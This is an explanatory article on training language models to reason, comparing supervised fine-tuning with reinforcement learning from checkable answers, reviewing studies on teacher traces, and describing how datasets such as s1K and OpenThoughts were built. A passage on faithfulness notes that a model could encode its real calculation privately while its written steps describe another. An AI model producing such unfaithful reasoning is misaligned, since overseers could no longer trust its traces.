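# Training language models to reason: imitating written solutions or learning from their own

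## Two ways to learn step-by-step reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a problem, it can answer directly or write out intermediate steps first. Researchers in this field call writing steps before an answer "reasoning", and Sebastian Raschka's 2025 essay *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* defines the word this way. The written steps are called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

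Developers have two main ways to train a model to write good traces. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they take complete solutions written by a person or another model and train the model to be more likely to produce exactly that text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they have the model write its own attempts, check the final answers with a program, and make the successful attempts more likely. RLVR can work without written solutions, but it needs problems with checkable answers and a model that sometimes gets them right. Many open models go through SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes this order as the standard.

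People wrote the early training traces. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind released about 100,000 algebra questions with rationales in plain words, and in 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, some 8,500 school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports an early GSM8K result in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% with steps and 5.2% after fine-tuning to answer without them. In 2022 researchers turned to prompts that get a model to write out steps without further training. Prompting proved unstable, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give as the reason for the return to fine-tuning in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. By then researchers had used the self-taught reasoner method (STaR, 2022) to train a model on its own successful rationales. The name reinforcement learning with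 verifiable rewards (RLVR) dates from late 2024. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, counts OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) as the first successful models of this type. A related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Why written steps help

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In each run, called a forward pass, the network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

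Nearly all these networks are transformers, which consist of stacked layers, and a forward pass goes through the stack once. Each layer can use only what the layer below computed at the same position in the text or an earlier one, so information moves through no more stages in one pass than there are layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit. A longer text lets the model do more computation in parallel but adds few sequential steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. At its maximum text length, the version with 27 billion parameters can carry out at most 11,662 simple operations in sequence between one token and the next, and each doubling of the text length raises this bound by only 20 operations.

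Writing a token gets around the limit because the next pass reads that token at the bottom of the stack, so a calculation too deep for one pass can continue over many. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T logical operations can solve. But the number of steps has to grow fast enough with the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that logarithmic growth adds little power, while growth in proportion to the length adds real power on sequential problems.

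Those theorems are about what some setting of the network's weights could do, but training might never find that setting. He and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task equivalent to tracking five objects through a list of shuffles. Models that wrote down the running result after each shuffle solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that had to answer immediately did well only when the list was short enough to follow in one pass.

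School arithmetic has the same structure. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used this problem in his 2025 lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*: Emily buys three apples and two oranges. Each orange costs 2 dollars, and the total is 13 dollars. What does each apple cost?

One possible reply is "3 dollars, because the oranges take 4 of the 13 and the other 9 pays for three apples". The arithmetic is correct, but the answer comes before the working. To write the 3, the model has to do the whole calculation within a pass or two, and nothing it writes afterwards can help. A terse textbook might print (13 − 2 × 2) / 3 = 3. This puts the working first but only sets up the sum; the pass that writes the token after the equals sign still has to multiply, subtract and divide. Karpathy preferred a reply that spreads the work out: the oranges cost 4, 13 − 4 = 9, 9 / 3 = 3. Each pass has one easy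 operation to do, and the 4 and the 9 stay in the text for later passes to read. A freelance labeller's essay, *One BIG problem with RLHF/post training*, reports that in 2024 one AI-training company's instructions for people writing training answers included sample answers that went against this advice.

The order may not matter with numbers this small. When Karpathy told ChatGPT to give the answer immediately, it got the price right. He then raised the numbers to 23 apples and 177 oranges, and ChatGPT's immediate answer was 5, which was wrong. When he let it write out its steps, it reached the correct price, 7. This is only one demonstration on one chatbot, but it fits the theory.

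DeepSeek-R1 produced quite different text when Karpathy gave it the original problem. It reached 3 dollars early on, wrote "let me check my math again to be sure", and went over the sum another way. It then set up an equation with the price of an apple as the unknown, got 3 again, and only then wrote a tidy solution for the reader. Textbook solutions leave out this kind of repeated checking, so a model trained on them would be unlikely to write it.

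### Imitating a fixed trace

Suppose a developer chooses the spread-out solution as training text. Let $x$ be the problem, $y^*$ the chosen solution with tokens $y^*_1, y^*_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta$ the model, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

averaged over all the solutions in the training set. At each position the model receives the problem and the solution up to that point, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually comes next. A token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training shifts the weights so as to bring the total down. The procedure is the same one that taught the model to predict web pages in the first place; only the text has changed.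 In reasoning SFT the solution consists of a trace followed by an answer, and the loss normally covers both.

In SFT, the model predicts each token from the reference solution's earlier tokens, so it never has to continue from a step it wrote itself, as it must when it works alone. The loss also doesn't distinguish tokens the model could work out from tokens it could only guess. If the target is (13 − 2 × 2) / 3 = 3, SFT raises the probability of the last 3 whether or not the model can do the calculation in a single pass. Karpathy concluded that a human labeller is badly placed to write the ideal trace, because a step that is trivial for a person may be too much for one pass, and steps that a person would carefully spell out may waste the model's tokens.

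### Learning from sampled traces

In RLVR the model writes the trace. A developer gives it the problem, samples an attempt $y$ token by token from $\pi_\theta$, and checks it. The check can be very crude. In an example from Lambert, a short program extracts the final number, compares it with a stored one, and ignores the reasoning. For the apples problem the stored number is 3, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

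The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, where the sum runs over all texts that the model could write. The checking program has no derivative with respect to the weights, and it does not need one:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

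The second equality uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ to turn the sum into an average over the model's own attempts, which a developer can estimate by sampling a few. This average is the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interprets as the product of the direction in weight space that makes a piece of text more likely and a number for how good the outcome was.

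Karpathy illustrated the procedure with fifteen attempts at one problem, four of them correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the four successes become more likely and the eleven failures contribute nothing to the update. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the group average, which here is 4/15 or about 0.27. The result is the attempt's advantage, 0.73 for each success and −0.27 for each failure, so training now also makes the failures less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction, though the expected update shrinks by one fifteenth because the group average includes the attempt itself.

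The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, since every reward equals the average. The second case is more serious in practice. Lv and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often works poorly with weak models and very hard tasks because no attempt earns a reward. SFT avoids this difficulty because it can train on a solution that the model would never have written.

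### The two updates side by side

Both methods update the model's weights along the gradient of a text's log-probability. They differ in where the text comes from and in the number that multiplies the gradient.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the trace | a person or another model | the model in training |
| Update for one trace | $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ | $A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ |
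| Multiplier | 1 for every trace | the advantage $A(y)$: positive for a success, negative for a failure |
| Requirement | written solutions | checkable answers and occasional success |

SFT raises the probability of someone else's tokens, while RLVR reweights the model's own tokens by reward. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes SFT's constant multiplier because it gives every reference solution the same weight, whether the model already solves that problem nine times in ten or never. The multiplier is the same for every solution, but the criticism somewhat overstates how uniform the updates are, because the gradient shrinks as the model comes to predict a token with near certainty.

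Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, go a step further and rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The reward here is 1 for reproducing the reference solution token for token and 0 for everything else, so an attempt at the apples problem that sets up an equation and finds the right price would get 0. Dividing by $\pi_\theta$ compensates for how rarely the model produces an exact match. If the model would write the reference once in a thousand attempts, that attempt is weighted by 1,000. SFT doesn't need sampling because this weight cancels the probability of sampling the reference.

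Wu and colleagues blame the division by probability for SFT's poor performance on unfamiliar problems, and they tried cancelling it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary SFT and 31.6 with the altered loss. The gain is large for a one-line code change, but it is less convincing as evidence for their explanation, because the derivation concerns the probability of the whole solution, while the method they tested corrects each token separately for numerical stability.

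In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Training text is on-policy if that model has just sampled it, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as a textbook, another model or, strictly speaking, an earlier version of the same model. When another model supplies or scores the text, the process is called distillation, with that model as the teacher and the model being trained as the student.

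SFT usually uses off-policy text and reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy text, but the mathematics requires neither pairing. In rejection sampling, a developer samples attempts from a model, discards those with wrong answers, and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. For a single problem with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and no baseline, the first SFT update points in the same direction as the policy gradient. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the trace and the teacher model scores each token.

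### Is the answer right, are the steps right, and did they produce it?

The reward in RLVR depends on one number at the end of the text, so when accuracy rises during training, a developer knows that more of the final answers are right. Step correctness is a separate property, which means that each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Faithfulness is a third property, which means that the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer. Writing on reasoning models often confuses these properties. Four short traces for the apples problem show how they differ.

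| Trace | Answer right? | Steps right? | Did the steps produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 / 3 = 3 | yes | yes | unclear from reading |
| The answer is 3, because 2 × 2 = 4, 13 − 4 = 9 and 9 / 3 = 3 | yes | yes | no, they come after it |
| Five pieces of fruit, less 2 dollars for an orange, leaves 3 | yes | no | unclear from reading |
| 2 × 2 = 5; 13 − 5 = 8; 8 / 3 = 2.67 | no | no | very probably |

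The nonsensical trace that subtracts dollars from pieces of fruit gets the full reward because its final answer, 3, is correct. Many of the simpler algorithms give every token in an attempt the same advantage, as Lambert explains, so training makes the senseless subtraction more likely along with the correct answer.

In the answer-first trace, the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer, because the model had already written the answer. The explanation might still accurately describe what happened inside the network as it produced the answer, but readers can't tell from the text whether it does.

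ChatGPT solved this same problem with no written steps, so even the well-ordered trace for such an easy sum may only display a result the model had already computed in one pass. This is less plausible for harder problems. He and colleagues prove that on tasks too sequential for any fixed number of passes, any accuracy above a certain ceiling must come from the content of the model's trace. But their proof does not require the trace to be faithful or even readable. A model could in principle carry the 9 forward in some code of its own while the surrounding English describes a different calculation.

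The trace with the error is the best evidence of the four. A calculation that starts from the mistaken 5 gives 2.67, and the problem as stated does not, so the model very probably used the steps it wrote.

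## Choosing whose solutions to imitate

A developer who chooses SFT can get solutions to train on from people or from models. Textbooks, contest archives and datasets such as GSM8K contain solutions that people wrote for other people. Skilled solvers can also write down all their thoughts as they work, but this takes them far longer. An open reasoning model can generate thousands of full reasoning traces at little cost. Companies such as OpenAI hide their closed models' traces, so a developer who wants to learn from one of these models has only its visible answers, its actions as an agent, and short summaries of its reasoning.

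Commercial pipelines often pass text through several models in many stages. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that this makes it hard to tell what any one teacher contributed. The useful evidence comes from smaller experiments that change the training text and keep the student model the same.

### Human working and model traces

Published solutions leave out most of the work of finding them. Two groups tried having good problem solvers add that work back and got nearly opposite results.

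In *REL*, Simonds and Lau (2024) used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. A solver talked through each problem aloud while software transcribed the speech. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, two small OpenAI models, then added more brainstorming and checks to the transcript while following the solver's approach. Finally, a person combined the pieces and replaced shallow self-checks with real ones. Simonds and Lau kept the solver's algebra errors out of the training set because, in early tests, such errors led models to make mistakes in calculations they had previously got right.

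After fine-tuning on 100 of these solutions, GPT-4o mini answered 18.89% of the test questions correctly, compared with 6.66% before. Training on the official AIME solutions did not help. The score stayed between 4% and 6% however many the model saw, including 5.56% with 1,000. Training on the human working also lengthened the model's average answer from 826 tokens to 2,152, while the official solutions shortened its answers, so some of the gap in scores may come from the extra room to calculate.

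The test was small. Simonds and Lau ran the 30 questions of AIME 2024 three times, so 18.89% means 17 correct answers out of 90, and 5.56% means 5. In the results section, however, they describe the test questions as coming from 2023 and earlier, the same years as the training problems. If that description is correct, the model may have seen some of the test questions in training.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, and in it training on human-written working failed. They took 50 hard problems from an online forum for contest mathematics and collected solutions from several sources. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, meaning it has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. They tested it on 256 problems from AIME and a second contest, HMMT, with 64 attempts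 at each problem. The table gives the share of single attempts that were right, and the share of problems for which the most common of the 64 answers was right.

| Training text for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Single attempts | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 20 | 17.10% | 27.73% |
| Traces from QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| Solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model | 4,953 | 11.49% | 14.45% |
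| Human working, first version | 50 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Human working, fourth version | 50 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| For comparison: Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, no further training | none | 11.72% | 16.14% |

The student outperformed a specialised mathematics model more than twice its size after training on twenty traces from QwQ, but reached less than half of that model's single-attempt score after training on fifty human solutions.

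The volunteers were all former contest competitors, and their solutions ran to about 3,000 tokens, far longer than a textbook's. For the first version, Du and colleagues asked them to record their thinking in great detail without copying the style of reasoning models. The second version added marked phases such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach". The third added a stage in which the solver tries special cases, as a teacher might suggest to a pupil. The researchers also noticed that people tend to solve a problem first and then write the conclusion before its support, whereas a model's trace shows results in the order in which they turn up. For the fourth version, the volunteers therefore put their steps back into a plausible order of discovery. None of the four versions worked, with single-attempt scores of 5.51%, 5.04%, 3.88% and 4.47%, respectively.

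The student did better under majority voting. With the first version, it got about one attempt in eighteen right, but its most common answer was right on 15% of the problems, nearly as many as for the 72-billion-parameter model. Its wrong answers must have varied widely, which looks more like unreliable execution than a lack of knowledge. It is also unclear whether the human solutions did harm or had no effect, since the same student scored 5.38% with no fine-tuning and 20 QwQ traces in its prompt.

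These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compared human working with different alternatives. Simonds and Lau compared it with terse official solutions and had no reasoning-model traces to include, because o1-mini hides its own. Du and colleagues compared it with reasoning-model traces but did not try textbook solutions. Training on human working could well give better results than training on textbook solutions but worse results than training on QwQ's traces. That still wouldn't explain why human working nearly tripled one student model's score and had no visible effect on the other's.

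The number of examples explains little, because GPT-4o mini had already reached about 11% after ten solutions. The students differed more, since GPT-4o mini was already trained as an assistant, while Qwen2.5-32B had to learn the whole style of answering from 50 solutions. But Qwen2.5-32B did learn this from 20 solutions written by QwQ.

Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style is the cause. Many people wrote their solutions, and 50 examples may be too few for a model to find what they have in common. In *REL*, the first author was the only annotator, and the same two models smoothed the solutions. Du and colleagues' data give this explanation some support. When they had a model edit the fourth version, the single-attempt score rose from 4.47% to 7.82% with one prompt and to 10.03% with another, though both scores were still well below the score with QwQ's traces.

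Another difference, which seems at least as important, is that GPT-4o mini helped write the solutions that Simonds and Lau then trained it on. The human solver supplied the strategy, but much of the wording came from GPT-4o mini. The human's strategy mattered because the trained models tried a simpler case or a trial-and-error search only if the human examples had shown them how.

### Text the student already finds probable

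Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, propose that wording of this kind is easier to learn from. They call a text familiar to a model if the model finds it probable before any training on it, and they measure familiarity by perplexity. For a solution $y$ of $N$ tokens to a problem $x$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

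The sum is the SFT loss for that solution, so perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If the student gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If the text has four tokens and the probability of one of them drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 5.3. A low perplexity means the student could almost have written the text itself.

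Ren and colleagues trained two open chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, on up to 1,000 problems from each of five datasets. They used either the dataset's human-written solutions or new ones from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. Both Mistral and Llama2 assigned higher probability to the GPT-4 and Claude solutions than to the human ones, and usually improved more after training on them. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 41.3% before training, 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. Llama2 gained less, and on programming tasks the source of its training solutions made almost no difference.

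Many researchers had attributed such results to detail, since models spell out more steps than people do. Ren and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite the human solutions to algebra problems in full detail. Mistral scored 22.3% after training on these rewritten solutions, which averaged 484 tokens. It scored 30.2% after training on solutions that GPT-4 wrote when given only the questions. These averaged 329 tokens, so greater detail does not explain the higher score.

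To isolate the effect of familiarity, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, which was meant to keep the same meaning, and sorted the versions into a low-perplexity (more familiar) set and a high-perplexity set. With GPT-4's algebra solutions, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the low-perplexity set (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% after training on the high-perplexity set (4.66). Across two teachers, two students and three datasets, the more familiar set gave better results in all twelve comparisons, by between a tenth of a point and almost eleven points.

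Twelve out of twelve is impressive, but the design has a weakness. Students trained on Claude's low-perplexity sets have exactly the same scores as those trained on Claude's direct answers in the main experiment, so the low-perplexity sets were probably the original answers and the high-perplexity sets the paraphrases. A model may explain something worse when it has to reword it, so some of the damage could come from clumsier explanations rather than from how familiar they are to the student.

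Another experiment avoids this problem by having the student answer each question first and GPT-4 then correct the mistakes, changing as little as possible. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own solutions and had little of GPT-4's style. Mistral did slightly better on algebra when trained on the corrected answers than on GPT-4's solutions (31.4% against 30.2%), better on the programming set HumanEval (40.9% against 36.5%), and a little worse on GSM8K (56.2% against 59.7%). For a developer who has a small student and access to a stronger model, having the stronger model correct the student's answers seems to work about as well as having it write the solutions.

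Later work found that the source with the lowest perplexity is not always the best one to train on. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Mistral on GSM8K problems with either step-by-step solutions or Claude's direct answers. The step-by-step solutions gave the better result (62.7% against 59.2%), although their perplexity was slightly higher (2.09 against 1.96). One problem is that perplexity measures only one exact wording, so it misses the other ways the student might have said the same thing. Repetitive text also gets a good score because each phrase makes the next one easy to predict, even if the student would rarely write that way.

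Their replacement, self-aligned perplexity, measures the perplexity of the candidate text with one of the student's own answers to a different question in the prompt as an example of style. This reversed the order in the GSM8K case, where the step-by-step solutions scored 2.26 and Claude's scored 2.45. A developer can compute this perplexity on about 50 sample solutions from each possible source and pick the source with the lowest average. Choosing this way gave an average accuracy of 64.19% across all their tasks and students, 0.66 points higher than always using Claude, the best single source.

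That gain is small on average, but the choice of source mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On a tool-use task, one student scored from 33.9% to 45.7% depending on the source of its training text, while on GSM8K the best and worst sources usually gave scores within two points of each other. As a rough test, Ren and colleagues suggest that the source matters on tasks where going from 100 training examples to 1,000 still brings a clear improvement.

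Familiarity also has a limit, because a student has little to learn from text that it already predicts almost perfectly. Its own correct answers come closest to this, and methods such as ReST-EM train on them. In the 2024 study, Mistral reached only 44.9% after training on its own correct GSM8K answers, compared with 59.7% after training on GPT-4's, although the set of its own answers also left out every problem that it could not solve in five tries.

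Du and colleagues' table supports the same point more strongly. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the student's base model with assistant training added, so its prose should be about as familiar to the student as any outside text. Yet training on nearly 5,000 of its solutions helped the student less than training on 20 traces from QwQ. The familiarity of the wording may help explain why the volunteers' prose taught so little and the polished solutions in *REL* taught so much, although neither group measured perplexity. It cannot explain why QwQ's traces worked better than the assistant model's solutions. Those traces must have contained something the student could follow but would not have written by itself.

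### When a stronger teacher is the wrong one

If traces have to be both new to the student and within its reach, the best teacher for a small model may be a fairly modest one. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li and colleagues, 2025) is usually cited for this. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as finding that small models do not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers, and can learn more from shorter, simpler traces.

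Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to how strong teachers are trained. RLVR does not reward a teacher for writing traces that another model can easily follow, and the traces often contain dead ends. Luo and colleagues trained three small students on 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with dead ends and, separately, on 10,000 without. The traces without dead ends generally led to higher accuracy and shorter answers. However, these traces are more likely to come from easy problems, so unless the two sets were matched for difficulty, the dead ends may not explain the whole difference.

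Their remedy is to rewrite the traces for a particular student. They train a separate rewriting model by reinforcement learning, and one part of its reward penalises the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{rewriter}}(c'_t \mid x, c, c'_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(c'_t \mid x, c'_{<t})\big),$$

where $c$ is the original trace, $c'$ the rewritten one and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The rewriter can see the original trace, and the student sees only the problem and the rewritten text so far. The penalty is small when the student can predict each next token almost as well as a model that already knows how the argument goes. A rewriter could satisfy this with bland filler, so a second part of the reward requires that the student, after reading the new trace, gives the final answer about the same probability as it does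 after reading the old one. If another model still finds a dead end in the rewritten trace, the reward is zero.

In effect, this applies the familiarity idea to producing texts rather than choosing among them. Luo and colleagues rewrite only the traces that contain dead ends. Students trained on the resulting set did better than students trained on the raw traces, especially on tasks unlike the training problems.

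Other evidence on small students is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues repeated their QwQ experiment with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and concluded that neither learned to reason from the traces. But they counted a model as successful only if it clearly beat the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, which is a high standard for such small models. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 show that small students can gain a great deal from a very strong teacher when the training set is large.

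Weak models aren't necessarily good teachers either. Simonds and Lau had their trained models write more solutions, but those from the smaller models were poor, so they trained GPT-4o mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GPT-4o's solutions instead. Llama picked up the style easily. Before this training, it had answered in one line that "strawberry" contains two r's. Afterward, it brainstormed three approaches, spelled the word out, counted the r's and checked its count, but still gave the same wrong answer.

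### Learning from a teacher whose trace is hidden

Many of the strongest teachers are closed models, and their providers return at most a summary of the reasoning. Researchers still disagree about how much this hurts the student model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* compared students trained on exact traces with students trained on high-level summaries. Both groups learned coding and defensive security work through SFT and a light round of reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact traces did better, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. O'Shei gives no scores, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its hidden traces are worth hiding, but the result is what one would expect if students learn part of the skill from the steps themselves.

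Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, got surprisingly far without the trace. They worked with agents, which have to choose dozens of actions in a row. Their students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, already reasoned well on single questions but were poor agents. At each turn the teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote a trace and then an action such as a shell command. The researchers turned this record into three kinds of training text:

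- the full trace followed by the action;
- an empty reasoning block followed by the action, with training on the action alone;
- an empty reasoning block, then a summary of the trace in at most two sentences, then the action.

They call the summary a CoT-proxy. They protected the student's existing abilities by penalizing drift from the original model, measured on the student's earlier answers to unrelated prompts. They tested the students on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps for a user, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes reported bugs in real software. All students could reason freely before acting during the tests. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

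| Training text | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 32B | SWE-bench, 4B | SWE-bench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Full trace and action | 29.2% | 27.8% | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Action only | 17.9% | 25.4% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Summary and action | 34.5% | 29.8% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Actions alone at least doubled the success rate in every column. Summaries gave the best average throughout, but their lead over full traces was statistically significant only for the small model on SWE-bench. In the other three columns, the results support at most the claim that summaries and full traces performed about equally.

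The researchers then switched to a closed teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used the summaries that OpenAI's service returns to any customer. They caution that a provider's terms may forbid training on its outputs. Luna completes 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks, compared with 60.7% for the open teacher, and its students also did better, with the 4B model reaching 48.2% and the 32B model 59.1%. When trained on actions alone, the 4B model reached 35.1% with Luna as its teacher and 17.9% with the open teacher. The mismatch between strong teachers and small students may therefore come partly from the teacher's long traces, and leaving those out may remove that part.

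The students' outputs at test time support this. Before training, the 4B model's reasoning had a median length of 541 tokens per turn. Training on full traces cut this to 70, close to the teacher's 66, and in the opening turns of a task, the student started its reasoning with the teacher's stock phrase, "The user wants", 85% of the time. The students trained without traces also reasoned more briefly than before, but they kept their own phrasing. Imitating the traces replaced the student's style of reasoning with the teacher's, which was not obviously an improvement for a model that could already reason.

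It also matters where the summary goes. The 4B student scored 34.5% on AppWorld when the summaries came after an empty reasoning block, but only 23.4% when Kopiczko and colleagues put the same summaries inside the block, as if they were the teacher's trace. Full traces gave 29.2%. A student trained with summaries inside the block presumably learns to think in two-sentence summaries. When they came after the block, they influenced what the student did, but it never wrote one at test time. This difference might reconcile the result with OpenAI's, since here too, summaries that replaced the trace did worse than the exact trace. O'Shei does not say where OpenAI's students saw their summaries.

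The summaries need not come from the teacher. When a model of the student's own size summarised the teacher's traces, the student did at least as well (36.9%). Kopiczko and colleagues also had a model explain each action after the fact from the task, the latest observation and the action itself, without seeing the teacher's reasoning. Training on these guesses still took the student to 29.0%, about two thirds of the way from actions alone to real summaries. But when the action-only training text included the visible commentary that the teacher wrote around its actions, the student's score dropped to 4.6%, worse than with no training at all.

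All of this relied on students that could already reason. At test time, Qwen3-4B fills its reasoning block using a skill from its earlier training, so it only had to learn which actions to take. Du and colleagues' base model had no such skill, and nothing in the *CoT-Proxy* results suggests that it could have learned to reason from actions and summaries alone.

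## Selecting and editing the traces

After choosing a teacher, a developer must decide which problems to give it and which of its traces to keep. These choices can produce datasets of very different sizes, such as the open datasets s1K, with 1,000 examples, and OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million. Their developers tested many of their choices by training students on alternative versions of the data.

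### Building s1K and OpenThoughts

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a large collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included old AIME problems, science olympiads, law school admission tests and 182 probability questions from a doctoral exam at Stanford. One of Google's Gemini reasoning models wrote a single trace and solution for each question. The researchers removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with their test problems, and then cut the pool down in stages:

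- Dropping questions on which the Gemini service had failed left 54,116, and dropping those with broken formatting, such as references to missing images, left 51,581.
- Two ordinary assistant models, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, tried every question. Dropping the questions that either model solved left 24,496.
- To fill the final set, the researchers repeatedly picked a field such as geometry at random and drew one question from it, favouring those with longer traces. They stopped at 1,000 questions from 50 fields. (384 of these came from sources they trusted enough to skip the difficulty test.)

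The researchers did not filter wrong answers out of s1K. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 53.6% of its solutions as correct, and the researchers accepted this because they wanted to capture the reasoning process.

Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random from the pool gave 36.7%, and training on questions spread evenly across fields, without regard to difficulty, gave 26.7%, the model's original score. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, though, so s1K's lead over the random set is four problems, and the full pool's lead over s1K is one.

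Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, worked on a much larger scale, running more than 1,000 experiments to test the pipeline one step at a time. For each option they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They added the best option, or a nearly equal one that was easier to scale up, to the pipeline before testing the next step.

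Students' scores depended heavily on the source of the questions. Students trained on the best of 27 sources of coding questions averaged 38.8, compared with 21.6 for the worst. Questions written by people had no consistent advantage over questions written by models. Mixing many sources lowered scores, from 41.3 with the two best coding sources to 36.4 with the best sixteen.

Within a source, hard questions worked best. For code, Guha and colleagues asked a small model to rate the difficulty of each question. For mathematics and science, they had a model answer the questions and kept the questions with the longest answers. In mathematics and code, these filters added four to six points compared with choosing questions at random.

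They next varied how strictly they removed duplicate questions and whether they sampled one, four or sixteen answers to each. In science, all nine combinations scored between 34.2 and 36.2. Adding a sixteenth answer to an old question seems to help about as much as adding an answer to a new one, which is useful because good questions are harder to find than answers. Guha and colleagues settled on sixteen answers per question, so their 1.2 million examples contain at most about 75,000 different questions. They removed exact duplicates in mathematics and science but not in code.

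Their teacher was QwQ-32B. Students trained on its traces scored about two points higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, although R1 itself outscores QwQ-32B on several of the tests, by as much as 23 points on one. The final set has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, which the researchers had kept out of their pipeline experiments. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 38.0%.

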